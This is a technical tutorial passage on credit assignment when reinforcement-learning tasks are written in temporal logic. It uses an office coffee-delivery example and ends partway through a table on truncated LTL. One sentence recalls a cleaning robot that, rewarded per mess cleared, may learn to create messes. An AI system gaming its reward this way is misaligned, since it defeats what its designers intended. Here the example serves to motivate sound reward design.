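# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning from linear temporal logic

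## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states, such as "the robot eventually reaches the door" or "the valve always stays shut". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 to specify how programs should behave. Researchers in reinforcement learning later used it to write an agent's task as a formula, instead of hand-crafting a reward for every situation. The agent then searches for behaviour that makes the formula true.

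Such formulas can be very short. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the task of balancing a pole on a cart as "always up", and that of swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as "eventually always up". But a formula is true or false of a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states the agent passes through), so its truth value does not show which of two hundred actions were responsible for the result. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a reward that may come much later.

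### Learning from reward

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. This restriction, called the Markov property, is awkward for temporal tasks.

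A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual aim is a policy with a high expected discounted return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

in which later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now is worth about 0.61 today. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage: how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average.

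Q-learning estimates the best achievable $Q$ from single steps of experience. After each step the agent computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state, and moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\text{target} - Q(s,a)\big].$$

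In a finite MDP, the estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that the experience can come from any policy.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy's own parameters $\theta$, in a direction proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

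Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. The methods handle continuous actions such as motor torques well, but Shao (2026) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that their gradient estimates are noisy. As a result, they need a lot of experience.

### A task in the office

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. It picks up coffee by stepping onto the coffee cell, delivers it by stepping onto the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations.

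We can state this with three propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step: $c$ (the agent is at the coffee), $o$ (it is at the office) and $d$ (it is on a decoration). A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of propositions true there. The coffee cell has the label $\{c\}$, and bare floor has the empty label $\varnothing$. (Toro Icarte and colleagues label steps $(s,a,s')$ instead of states, but this makes no difference in the office.) LTL adds operators that express conditions on the sequence of labels.

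| Operator | Written | True at a step when | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | $\mathsf{X}\,c$: coffee one step from now |
| eventually | $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | $\mathsf{F}\,o$: the agent gets to the office |
| always | $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$: no decoration ever breaks |
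| until | $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that | $\neg d\,\mathsf{U}\,c$: coffee, with no breakage on the way |

Next and until are the only temporal operators needed, since $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$. Until is stricter than the English word because its second argument must eventually hold. An agent that stands still forever breaks nothing, but it violates $\neg d\,\mathsf{U}\,c$ because it never gets the coffee.

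The whole task is

$$(\neg d)\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(c \wedge ((\neg d)\;\mathsf{U}\;(o \wedge \neg d))\big).$$

The nested formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner until describes the second leg, where the agent must avoid decorations on the way to the office and in the office itself. The outer until describes the first leg, which must end at the coffee, at a moment from which the second leg also succeeds. The simpler formula $\mathsf{F}\,c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg d$ does not enforce this order, since an agent could satisfy it by visiting the office before the coffee. It also forbids breakages after the delivery, which the nested formula allows.

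Because the agent's surroundings may be random, one policy can produce trajectories that satisfy the formula and others that violate it. The natural score for a policy is therefore its satisfaction probability, which Yang and colleagues write as

$$P_{w \sim \pi}\big(L(w) \models \varphi\big),$$

the chance that a trajectory $w$ produced by $\pi$ has labels that satisfy $\varphi$. This is not the same as a discounted return, even if the agent gets a reward of exactly 1 for success. Suppose a ten-step route squeezes past a decoration and succeeds nine times in ten, while a thirty-step detour always succeeds. Satisfaction probability favours the detour, 1 against 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and the reward arriving on the last step, the discounted returns are about 0.75 for the detour and 0.82 for the short cut, so an ordinary learner would settle on the riskier route.

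### Attempts that end

Standard LTL is a logic of infinite sequences, which suits systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, better than tasks that end, such as fetching coffee. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTL on finite sequences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The finite version, LTLf, has the same grammar, but its operators range only up to the last step, so "eventually" means at or before the last step and "always" means at every step through the last.

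Some formulas change meaning considerably on finite trajectories. On an infinite trajectory, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$ ("always eventually coffee") requires infinitely many visits to the coffee cell. On a finite one, it requires only that the agent be at the coffee at the last step, because that step too must have coffee at or after it. "Eventually always coffee" reduces to the same condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the next operator. At the last step, the strong next is always false and the weak next always true, because there is no next step. The office formula contains no next and carries over to finite attempts unchanged.

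De Giacomo and Vardi also recall that LTLf can express exactly what star-free regular expressions can, so no LTLf formula picks out the trajectories of even length, although a two-state machine can.

### The automaton and the product

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of labels one by one and ends in an accepting state exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. Three states are enough for the office task.

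```
   floor, o            floor, c             anything
    +---+               +---+                +---+
    |   v               |   v                |   v
    ( u0 ) ---- c ----> ( u1 ) ---- o ----> (( u2 ))
       |                   |
       d                   d
       v                   v
     fails               fails
```

Each state represents the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. In $u_0$, this is the entire formula. In $u_1$, the agent has the coffee, and only the inner part, $(\neg d)\,\mathsf{U}\,(o \wedge \neg d)$, remains. In $u_2$, the accepting state, nothing remains. Reaching a decoration before delivering the coffee ends the run in failure. Definitions that require a transition for every label add a fourth, dead state for these cases.

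The coffee and the office now have one floor cell between them, and the agent makes two attempts from the same starting point.

| Step | Successful attempt | Automaton | Failed attempt | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | $u_0$ | | $u_0$ |
| 1 | floor, $\varnothing$ | $u_0$ | office, $\{o\}$ | $u_0$ |
| 2 | floor, $\varnothing$ | $u_0$ | the cell between, $\varnothing$ | $u_0$ |
| 3 | coffee, $\{c\}$ | $u_1$ | coffee, $\{c\}$ | $u_1$ |
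| 4 | the cell between, $\varnothing$ | $u_1$ | decoration, $\{d\}$ | fails |
| 5 | office, $\{o\}$ | $u_2$, accepts | | |

The early visit to the office in the failed attempt has no effect on the automaton, which stays in $u_0$. An attempt also fails if time runs out while the agent is still carrying the coffee, because the automaton then ends in $u_1$, which is not an accepting state.

The automaton becomes useful to a learner once its state joins the state of the environment. The product MDP has pairs $(s,u)$ as its states, and its transition probabilities are

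$$p^{\times}\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. The grid moves at random as before, and the automaton follows along deterministically. The agent gets a reward of 1 on entering $u_2$ and 0 on every other step.

A reward for satisfying a formula depends on the whole history, whereas Q-learning assumes a reward that depends only on the current step. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) note in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* that Q-learning therefore does not apply directly, and they build on an earlier proof that using the product of the grid and the automaton solves this problem. Every policy on the product corresponds to a history-dependent policy on the original grid with the same expected return, and vice versa. It is enough to run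 the automaton alongside the agent and give the agent the automaton's current state at each step, without constructing the full product.

Pairing each environment state with an automaton state enlarges the state space. A grid of 100 cells and a three-state automaton make 300 pairs, and if the designer adds separate formulas, the sizes of their automata multiply. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, an automaton that has rewards attached to it and whose structure is available to the learner. Tasks that go on forever, such as patrolling two rooms in turn, require automata over infinite sequences, such as Büchi automata.

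### Credit and what stands in its way

The credit assignment problem goes back to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) restates the problem as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Most algorithms use $Q$ or the advantage as their estimate, but Pignatelli and colleagues question whether either quantity is quite what Minsky meant. They give the example of an agent whose first move alone decides the result, so its later moves deserve no credit even though they all belong to an optimal policy. The same problem, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) calls a "shared bottleneck", arises in training language-model agents because they may take from ten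 to over a hundred turns for a single reward at the end.

In the office, three separate things make credit hard to assign.

One difficulty is missing memory. The environment state does not show which parts of the task are done, so it is not enough to determine the right action. In the cell between the coffee and the office, an agent without coffee should go towards the coffee, while an agent with coffee should go towards the office. If the state records only the agent's position, the two situations are identical, and Q-learning blends their returns into one estimate that suits neither, however much experience the agent gathers. The product MDP removes this difficulty completely, because $(s,u_0)$ and $(s,u_1)$ are different states with their own values.

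Sparse reward is a separate problem in which almost all trajectories receive the same reward, so the agent has little to learn from. Suppose an untrained agent moves at random and completes one delivery in ten thousand attempts. In every other attempt the reward is 0 throughout, and if the table of $Q$ values started at 0, the bracket in the Q-learning update is 0 as well. Before its first delivery, the agent can break vases and fetch coffee thousands of times and its table will still contain only zeros. Adding the automaton state does not change this, since reaching $u_1$ gives no reward. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) calls the reward from an LTL automaton "fundamentally sparse" because the agent may reach several intermediate automaton states by chance and have no way to tell that one of them is closer to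 success.

Pignatelli and colleagues give a way to put a number on sparsity. With $Z$ for the return, an MDP is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(Z \mid s)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the predicted distribution of the return changes once the action is known. Taking the maximum over policies makes this a property of the task, so the actions of an untrained policy can be much less informative than the maximum. For a policy that reliably carries coffee to the office door, the last move would be very informative about the return, but a random policy hardly ever gets that far.

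Credit assignment overlaps somewhat with exploration, the search for experience worth learning from. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that exploration has to find the first successes and credit assignment has to make use of them. They say it is an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to improve.

Delayed reward remains a problem even once the agent starts to succeed, because the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. The move onto the coffee cell is necessary but earns no reward at the time. Suppose the agent has found a twenty-step route without loops and repeats it exactly. On the first trip, basic Q-learning raises the value of only the final move. On the second trip, the value of the move before that rises a little, because its successor now has a positive value. The value of the first move doesn't rise until the twentieth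 trip. A plain policy-gradient method instead assigns credit too broadly. If it weights every action by the return of the whole trajectory, a successful trip makes all its actions more likely, a pointless loop around the mail room as much as the turn towards the coffee. Only averaging over many trips separates the useful actions from the useless ones.

People often conflate sparse and delayed reward, as Pignatelli and colleagues complain, but either can occur without the other. Without the decorations, an agent with plenty of time will often deliver the coffee even by walking at random, so its reward is delayed but not sparse. Reward is sparse but immediate when only one of a keypad's ten thousand codes opens a door, and does so at once.

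Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the effects of sparse and delayed reward in a model that can be solved analytically. An agent picks a series of velocities, and most of its reward depends on how close its final position is to a target. The reward becomes sparser as the target shrinks, and adding time steps spreads the credit over more actions. The time to learn grows roughly as $e^{x/2}/x$ for large $x$, where $x$ is the agent's initial squared distance from the target relative to the target's effective size. It also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but does not depend on the number of time steps. Delay adds a second, fairly short phase in which an agent that already hits the target learns to take a straight path to it.

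That is good evidence for treating the two as distinct, but weaker evidence that delay is harmless in general. Vastola and Rajan track the average update, so they leave out sampling noise, which is a large part of why long delays cause trouble in practice. They also give each time step its own parameters, which they call unrealistic. The final position in their model is the sum of the moves, so the order of the moves doesn't affect whether the agent hits the target. In the office, by contrast, an agent that visits the right cells still fails if it goes to the coffee second.

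## Rewards that depend on history, 1996 to 2014

Researchers in automated planning encountered the problem of missing memory before researchers in reinforcement learning did. A planner is given the probability of every transition and computes a policy without acting in the environment. The standard planning algorithms use dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. Like Q-learning, they assume that the reward depends only on the current step.

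Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave the example of a robot that should deliver coffee only when someone has asked for it. Two deliveries can look alike, but only one that follows a request should be rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes how a robot that cannot tell them apart may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask for it and the cost of making it.

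A designer can fix this case by hand, adding a variable that records whether a request is outstanding. For more complicated behaviour, finding a small but sufficient set of variables is much harder. Bacchus and colleagues therefore let the designer write a temporal formula and gave an algorithm that determines what history to record.

### Compiling a formula into memory

Their formulas describe the past, because an agent should earn rewards for what it has already done. Past LTL mirrors the ordinary kind.

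| Operator | Written | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| previously | $\mathsf{Y}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held one step earlier |
| once | $\mathsf{O}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier step |
| always so far | $\mathsf{H}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and held at every earlier step |
| since | $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or held earlier, and $\varphi$ has held at every step after that |

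The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the agent receives that number at every step where the formula is true of the history so far. With $g$ for a delivery and $r$ for a request, $g \wedge \mathsf{Y}(\neg g\,\mathsf{S}\,r)$ rewards only the first delivery after each request. The office task becomes

$$o \wedge \mathsf{O}\,c \wedge \mathsf{H}\,\neg d,$$

which is true when the agent is at the office, has been to the coffee and has broken nothing.

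The algorithm relies on an operation called regression. Given a formula $\varphi$ and the current state $s_n$, regression produces the condition that the earlier history had to meet for $\varphi$ to be true now:

$$s_0 \ldots s_n \models \varphi \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s_0 \ldots s_{n-1} \models \mathrm{Regr}(\varphi, s_n).$$

On bare floor, the office formula regresses to "false", since the agent is not at the office whatever its history. In the office itself it regresses to $\mathsf{O}\,c \wedge \mathsf{H}\,\neg d$, so the reward depends on whether those two conditions held one step earlier. Regressing them produces no new conditions to track. $\mathsf{O}\,c$ regresses to "true" on the coffee cell and to itself everywhere else, while $\mathsf{H}\,\neg d$ regresses to "false" on a decoration and to itself everywhere else. Two bits of memory are therefore enough. A history with no coffee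 and no breakage corresponds to the automaton state $u_0$, and one with coffee but no breakage to $u_1$. Any history with a breakage corresponds to the dead state, and a delivery ends the attempt.

The algorithm attaches such conditions to the states of the environment and keeps only the combinations that the agent can reach. Bacchus and colleagues work through the formula $q \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}p$, which rewards $q$ if $p$ held two steps ago, in an environment with four states, one for each combination of $p$ and $q$. The expanded environment has twelve states. When $q$ is false now, only the value of $p$ one step ago can still affect a future reward, so the two states where $q$ is false need two versions each. When $q$ is true, the value of $p$ two steps ago also matters, so the other two states need four versions each.

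Remembering the history can multiply the number of states by up to $2^L$ in the simplest version of the algorithm, where $L$ is the total length of the reward formulas. Exponential growth is unavoidable for some formulas. For example, rewarding the agent whenever $p$ held exactly $n$ steps ago requires remembering the last $n$ values of $p$, which have $2^n$ possible combinations.

### Building only the memory that the search needs

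Bacchus and colleagues reported no implementation. Ten years later, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues released the first one, a planner called NMRDPP, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006). In one demonstration, the agent can flip or tilt a coin. It receives a reward of 5 for its first heads and 1 for each run of heads, heads, tails. The coin has two states, and the planner's smallest equivalent MDP has six.

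They also proposed a translation that runs forwards. The designer writes an ordinary LTL formula with an additional symbol meaning "the reward arrives now", here written $\mathit{pay}$. The formula

$$\neg p\;\mathsf{U}\;(p \wedge \mathit{pay})$$

rewards the first occurrence of $p$. (Their "until" is weak, so $p$ need not ever happen.) After each step, the planner replaces the formula by whatever remains to be satisfied. As long as $p$ is false, the formula stays as it was. At the first step with $p$, the planner tries out what would follow if there were no reward. The formula collapses to "false", so a reward must be due. With the reward, the formula becomes "true", and later occurrences of $p$ earn nothing. The remaining formula serves as the memory, just as each state of the office automaton stands for the unfinished part of the task.

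This lets a planner construct states only as its search reaches them, but it cannot look ahead. If a formula rewards $q$ ten steps after $p$, the planner will keep track of $p$ even in places from which $q$ is impossible. Thiébaux and colleagues found in experiments that this tradeoff was usually worthwhile. The careful method from 1996, which removes all useless memory first, did not save enough to justify the extra work. The simple 1996 method, which stores the truth of every part of every formula, was often an order of magnitude slower than the careful one.

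In all of this work, rare rewards caused no special trouble. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the value of a state that random behaviour would almost never reach, whereas a learner has to find the reward before it can compute anything from it. If the reward is forty steps away, the planner may need forty sweeps of dynamic programming over the states to carry its value back to the start, but those sweeps take only computing time.

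### Learning without a model

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. Their tasks go on forever, such as visiting two regions again and again while avoiding a third:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,A \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,B \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg C.$$

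A finite automaton that accepts on its last step is no use for a task with no last step. They translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton instead, which has one or more pairs $(G_i, B_i)$ of sets of states. It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. In the product of environment and automaton, each pair gives its own reward function:

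$$W_i(s,u) = \begin{cases} w_G > 0 & \text{if } u \in G_i,\\ w_B < 0 & \text{if } u \in B_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent learns a separate policy for each pair, and a graph algorithm then checks which of them satisfies the formula. Sadigh and colleagues justify the rewards with a theorem. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for one of the pairs, any algorithm that maximises the expected discounted reward will find such a policy, provided $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and $w_B$ is negative enough. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later pointed out that these rewards can fail when there are several pairs, or when the agent can circle forever in a region that does not satisfy the formula.

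The agent learns the policy by counting how often each action leads from one environment state to another and using these frequencies to update its values. The environment's transitions don't depend on the automaton's state, so each observed transition improves the estimates for all product states that share that environment state. The agent also resets the automaton after a violation or a fixed time without progress. Without these resets, one visit to $C$ would leave the agent in a part of the product where no reward is possible.

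In Sadigh and colleagues' first case study, the agent moves around a grid of 25 cells. Each action names a diagonal. In open space, the agent moves one cell in either of the two directions that make up that diagonal, with probability 0.4 each, or stays put with probability 0.2. The product has 150 states, six automaton states for each cell. Sadigh and colleagues set the rewards to $+500$ and $-500$ and $\gamma$ to 0.98, and let the agent act at random for 600 trials of 200 steps each. They show a trajectory of 1,000 steps under the learned policy. In at least one cell, the policy chooses different actions for different automaton states, which a policy based only on the agent's position could not do.

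The other case study concerns traffic lights at two junctions. The formula requires that two roads eventually always have room for more cars, that the queues on the other two become short again and again, and that one light stays green for at least 45 seconds. The traffic model has 320 states and the automaton has 37, so the product has 11,840. A fixed schedule that changed the lights every three time steps failed, as did a policy computed from an approximate model of the traffic, although that policy did much better. When the agent continued learning from the true traffic dynamics, its policy "empirically often satisfies" the formula. Sadigh and colleagues give no success rate and show one sample trajectory for each controller.

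These results are good evidence that the memory works, but they provide little evidence about learning from sparse reward. In the grid, 600 trials of 200 steps come to 120,000 random moves, or an average of 1,200 for each of the 100 combinations of cell and action. At the traffic lights, the agent started from a policy that already did reasonably well, so it did not have to find successful behavior from scratch.

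### The same rewards at the same times

Bacchus and colleagues require the enlarged process to give each trajectory exactly the rewards it had in the original. The enlarged process fully solves the problem of missing memory, but rewards remain as sparse and delayed as before, because an agent acting at random encounters them just as often and just as late in the episode.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) still uses the product to make the reward depend on the current step, and adds separate techniques to deal with sparse reward, because goals written in logic produce it "by definition".

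A longer errand shows how severe the problem can get. Suppose the agent has to fetch coffee, take it to the office, fetch the mail and take that to the office too:

$$\mathsf{F}\big(c \wedge \mathsf{F}(o \wedge \mathsf{F}(m \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o))\big).$$

Suppose also that an agent moving at random completes each stage with probability 0.1 once it has completed the one before, and otherwise runs out of time.

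| Stage completed | Chance in one episode | Average wait for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| coffee fetched | 0.1 | 10 episodes |
| coffee delivered | 0.01 | 100 episodes |
| mail fetched | 0.001 | 1,000 episodes |
| mail delivered | 0.0001 | 10,000 episodes |

If only the complete errand earns a reward, the agent needs 10,000 episodes on average to receive its first one, and it has a 37% chance of having received none by then. In that time, it will have fetched the coffee about a thousand times without learning anything from it.

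With a reward for every stage, the agent gets its first one after about ten episodes. Once it has learned to fetch the coffee nine times out of ten, it will deliver the coffee by chance about once in eleven episodes. If it learns each later stage equally well, the next two waits are about twelve and fourteen episodes. The four waits add up to fewer than fifty episodes, plus the practice each stage takes. With a single reward at the end, the difficulties of the stages would multiply instead of adding up. Extra rewards can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping avoids this.

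Chains of simple choices have the same problem. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) uses a test called the Blind Cliffwalk, in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions $n$ times in a row and any mistake ends the episode. Random behaviour succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in 65,000 for $n = 16$. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) avoids this problem by starting the agent next to the goal, where a single right action brings the reward, and working backwards. The training needed then grows with the square of the length of the chain instead of exponentially. But the method needs a successful demonstration to take its starting points from, and an environment that can start from any of them.

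### Forty steps back from one success

Suppose the agent finally completes an errand in forty steps and receives a reward of 1 on the last step. It can now learn from that reward, but most of the forty actions happened long before the reward arrived.

As on the twenty-step coffee route, one-step Q-learning without stored experience carries value back one step per successful trip, so the value of the first action stays at 0 until the fortieth such trip. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, its first change is only $0.1^{40}$ of its correct value. The first action takes about 400 trips to reach half of its correct value, against seven for the last action. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates needed to correct such errors grows exponentially with the delay. On a single route that the agent repeats exactly, the first change is exponentially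 small, but the number of trips needed grows only in proportion to the route's length.

Forty trips would take fewer than the 400,000 episodes implied by the untrained success rate, because the agent learns the end of the route first and then finishes more often whenever it gets close. For the early stages, though, it still explores at random.

A policy-gradient method has no such lag. It changes the probabilities of all forty actions after the first success, but if the final reward is its only information, it gives them all the same weight:

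$$R \sum_{t=1}^{40} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Any pointless loop on the route gets this weight too, until enough other successes average it out. At the untrained rate, collecting a hundred successes would take a million episodes, and with only a handful the policy can easily learn the loop. The same problem arises when a language model receives one reward for a long answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the basic method's high variance to every token (a word or part of a word) receiving the same signal, whatever it contributed.

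Discounting distinguishes early actions from late ones only by their distance from the reward. Sadigh and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a reward of 1 in the state reached after forty moves is worth $\gamma^{40}$ at the start, or about 0.015 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, one away and one back. This lowers the value by about 0.003 at the start and by 0.17 one move from the goal. An exact table can represent both differences, but a neural network whose estimates are off by 0.01 cannot reliably distinguish a good first move from a bad one.

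A discount factor closer to 1 helps here. With the 0.98 used in Sadigh and colleagues' grid, a reward forty steps away keeps 0.45 of its value, and their theorem requires a high $\gamma$ anyway. But the agent then has to estimate rewards over a longer and less predictable future. Pignatelli and colleagues also object to using recency to assign credit, since it favours actions near the reward even if an early action decided the outcome. In the office example, picking up the coffee matters as much as the final step through the door.

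### Replay, longer returns and baselines

Once the agent has succeeded, it can avoid much of the delay. Experience replay stores past transitions and applies the Q-learning update to them again, without new steps in the environment. The order of these updates matters a great deal, because an agent that draws transitions at random has to draw the last one, then the one before it, and so on, to carry the reward back to the start. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) starts from the last transition and works backwards, so that each update uses the new value of the step after it. *ReversedQ* (2026) also replaces a forward pass through the episode with a backward one to remove the delay.

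Multi-step returns reduce the same delay by changing the update. The agent adds the rewards of the next $n$ steps to the estimated value of the state it then reaches, instead of using one reward and the estimated value of the next state. With $n = 10$, value moves back ten transitions per episode. If $n$ covers the whole episode, the agent needs no estimate, and value reaches the first action after one episode.

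The differences are large for the forty-step route. The last row of the table is for an agent that has also stored its 10,000 episodes so far, at forty transitions each.

| Method | Successful trips before the first action gains any value | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| one-step Q-learning, no replay | 40 | 1,600 |
| ten-step returns, no replay | 4 | 160 |
| return of the whole episode | 1 | 40 |
| replay, backwards through the successful episode | 1 | 40 |
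| replay, random order, only the successful episode stored | 1 | about 1,600 |
| replay, random order, all episodes stored | 1 | about 16 million |

Longer returns include the luck and exploratory mistakes of every step they cover, so they vary more from trip to trip. The table does not show this variance. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the choice of return length as a trade-off between this variance and the bias from relying on estimates that are still wrong.

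The last row is why Schaul and colleagues developed their method, which replays a transition more often when its last update produced a large error. On the Blind Cliffwalk, with a single success in the memory, a good replay order reduced the number of updates by orders of magnitude. The method also beat random replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. But Schaul and colleagues state that they take the contents of the memory as given, and no replay order can help an agent learn about a reward from 9,999 failures. Their greedy version also needs random or optimistic starting values, because if all values start at zero, almost every transition appears to have no error and goes to the back of the queue.

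A learned baseline fixes a different weakness, which is that the policy gradient gives every action the same weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form for language models, which weights each action by $R - b$, the final reward minus a baseline. If $b$ is the average reward for the task, the updates become less noisy, but all forty actions still share one weight. GRPO, a popular method for language models, compares several attempts at the same task. On the four-stage errand, a group of 64 untrained attempts would contain no success more than 99% of the time, and the comparison would then give zero for every attempt.

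A baseline that depends on the current state can do better. If $V$ estimates the chance of eventual success, the change in $V$ from one step to the next shows whether that step helped. This is where the product MDP does contribute to credit assignment, since $V$ can only be accurate if it depends on the automaton state as well as the agent's position. For the untrained agent, the correct values at the start and after each of the four stages are

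$$0.0001,\quad 0.001,\quad 0.01,\quad 0.1,\quad 1.$$

Fetching the coffee therefore earns credit of 0.0009, and delivering the mail earns 0.9. A loop that returns the agent to where it was earns almost no credit. Even with a perfect baseline, the first stage gets a thousandth as much credit as the last, because fetching the coffee does little for an agent that will almost certainly fail later. As the agent masters the later stages, the credit for the earlier ones rises.

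Arjona-Medina and colleagues turn a similar idea into a new reward. They train a network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions, and reward the agent at each step with the change in the prediction. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the optimal policies do too, and the agent receives much of the reward soon after the action responsible for it. Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, show that good value estimates are also practical for language models. They put privileged information in the prompt of the model that estimates the values, and the policy improves faster than with the outcome reward alone.

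All of these estimates must be learned from episodes with different outcomes. If every return so far is 0, the best prediction is 0 everywhere, and neither a baseline nor a redistributed reward favors one action over another. Manvi and colleagues can train their value functions on existing data before the agent starts. This helps if the data contain successes, but there may be none for a newly written formula.

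## Truncated LTL, from 2016

A learner can improve even if every attempt so far has failed, as long as some failures score higher than others. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) introduced truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which provides such scores, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They designed it for robots, whose states consist of continuous quantities such as joint angles and distances. Like an LTLf formula, a TLTL formula is true or false of a finite trajectory. It also gives the trajectory a robustness, a number that measures by how much the trajectory satisfies the formula (if positive) or violates it (if negative).

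Li and colleagues also wanted an alternative to hand-made rewards, which can differ from what the designer meant. They repeat a known example in which an office-cleaning robot, rewarded for each mess it clears up, may learn to make messes first.

### Formulas over numbers

The basic statements of TLTL are predicates of the form $f(s) < b$, where $f$ is a function of the state and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the office is a continuous floor instead of a grid, and $D_c(s)$ is the agent's distance from the coffee. The proposition $c$ ("the agent is at the coffee") then becomes the predicate $D_c(s) < 0.2$. Its truth value is the same as before, but the distance can now be used to grade how well a state satisfies it.

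TLTL has the usual logical connectives and the four temporal operators of LTL, plus a new one, "then". The formula $\varphi\,\mathsf{T}\,\psi$ is true if $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ held at an earlier one. The office task becomes

$$(c\;\mathsf{T}\;o) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg d,$$

which agrees with the nested "until" formula as long as the attempt ends at the delivery. For predicates, $\varphi\,\mathsf{T}\,\psi$ means the same as $\mathsf{F}(\varphi \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\psi)$, so the operator adds convenience and no expressive power. It doesn't forbid an early visit to the office. A designer who wants to forbid that has to add $\neg o\;\mathsf{U}\;c$.

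Three existing logics came close to what Li and colleagues wanted. They describe them as follows.

| Logic | Basic statements | Degree of satisfaction | Trajectories | Time bounds on operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
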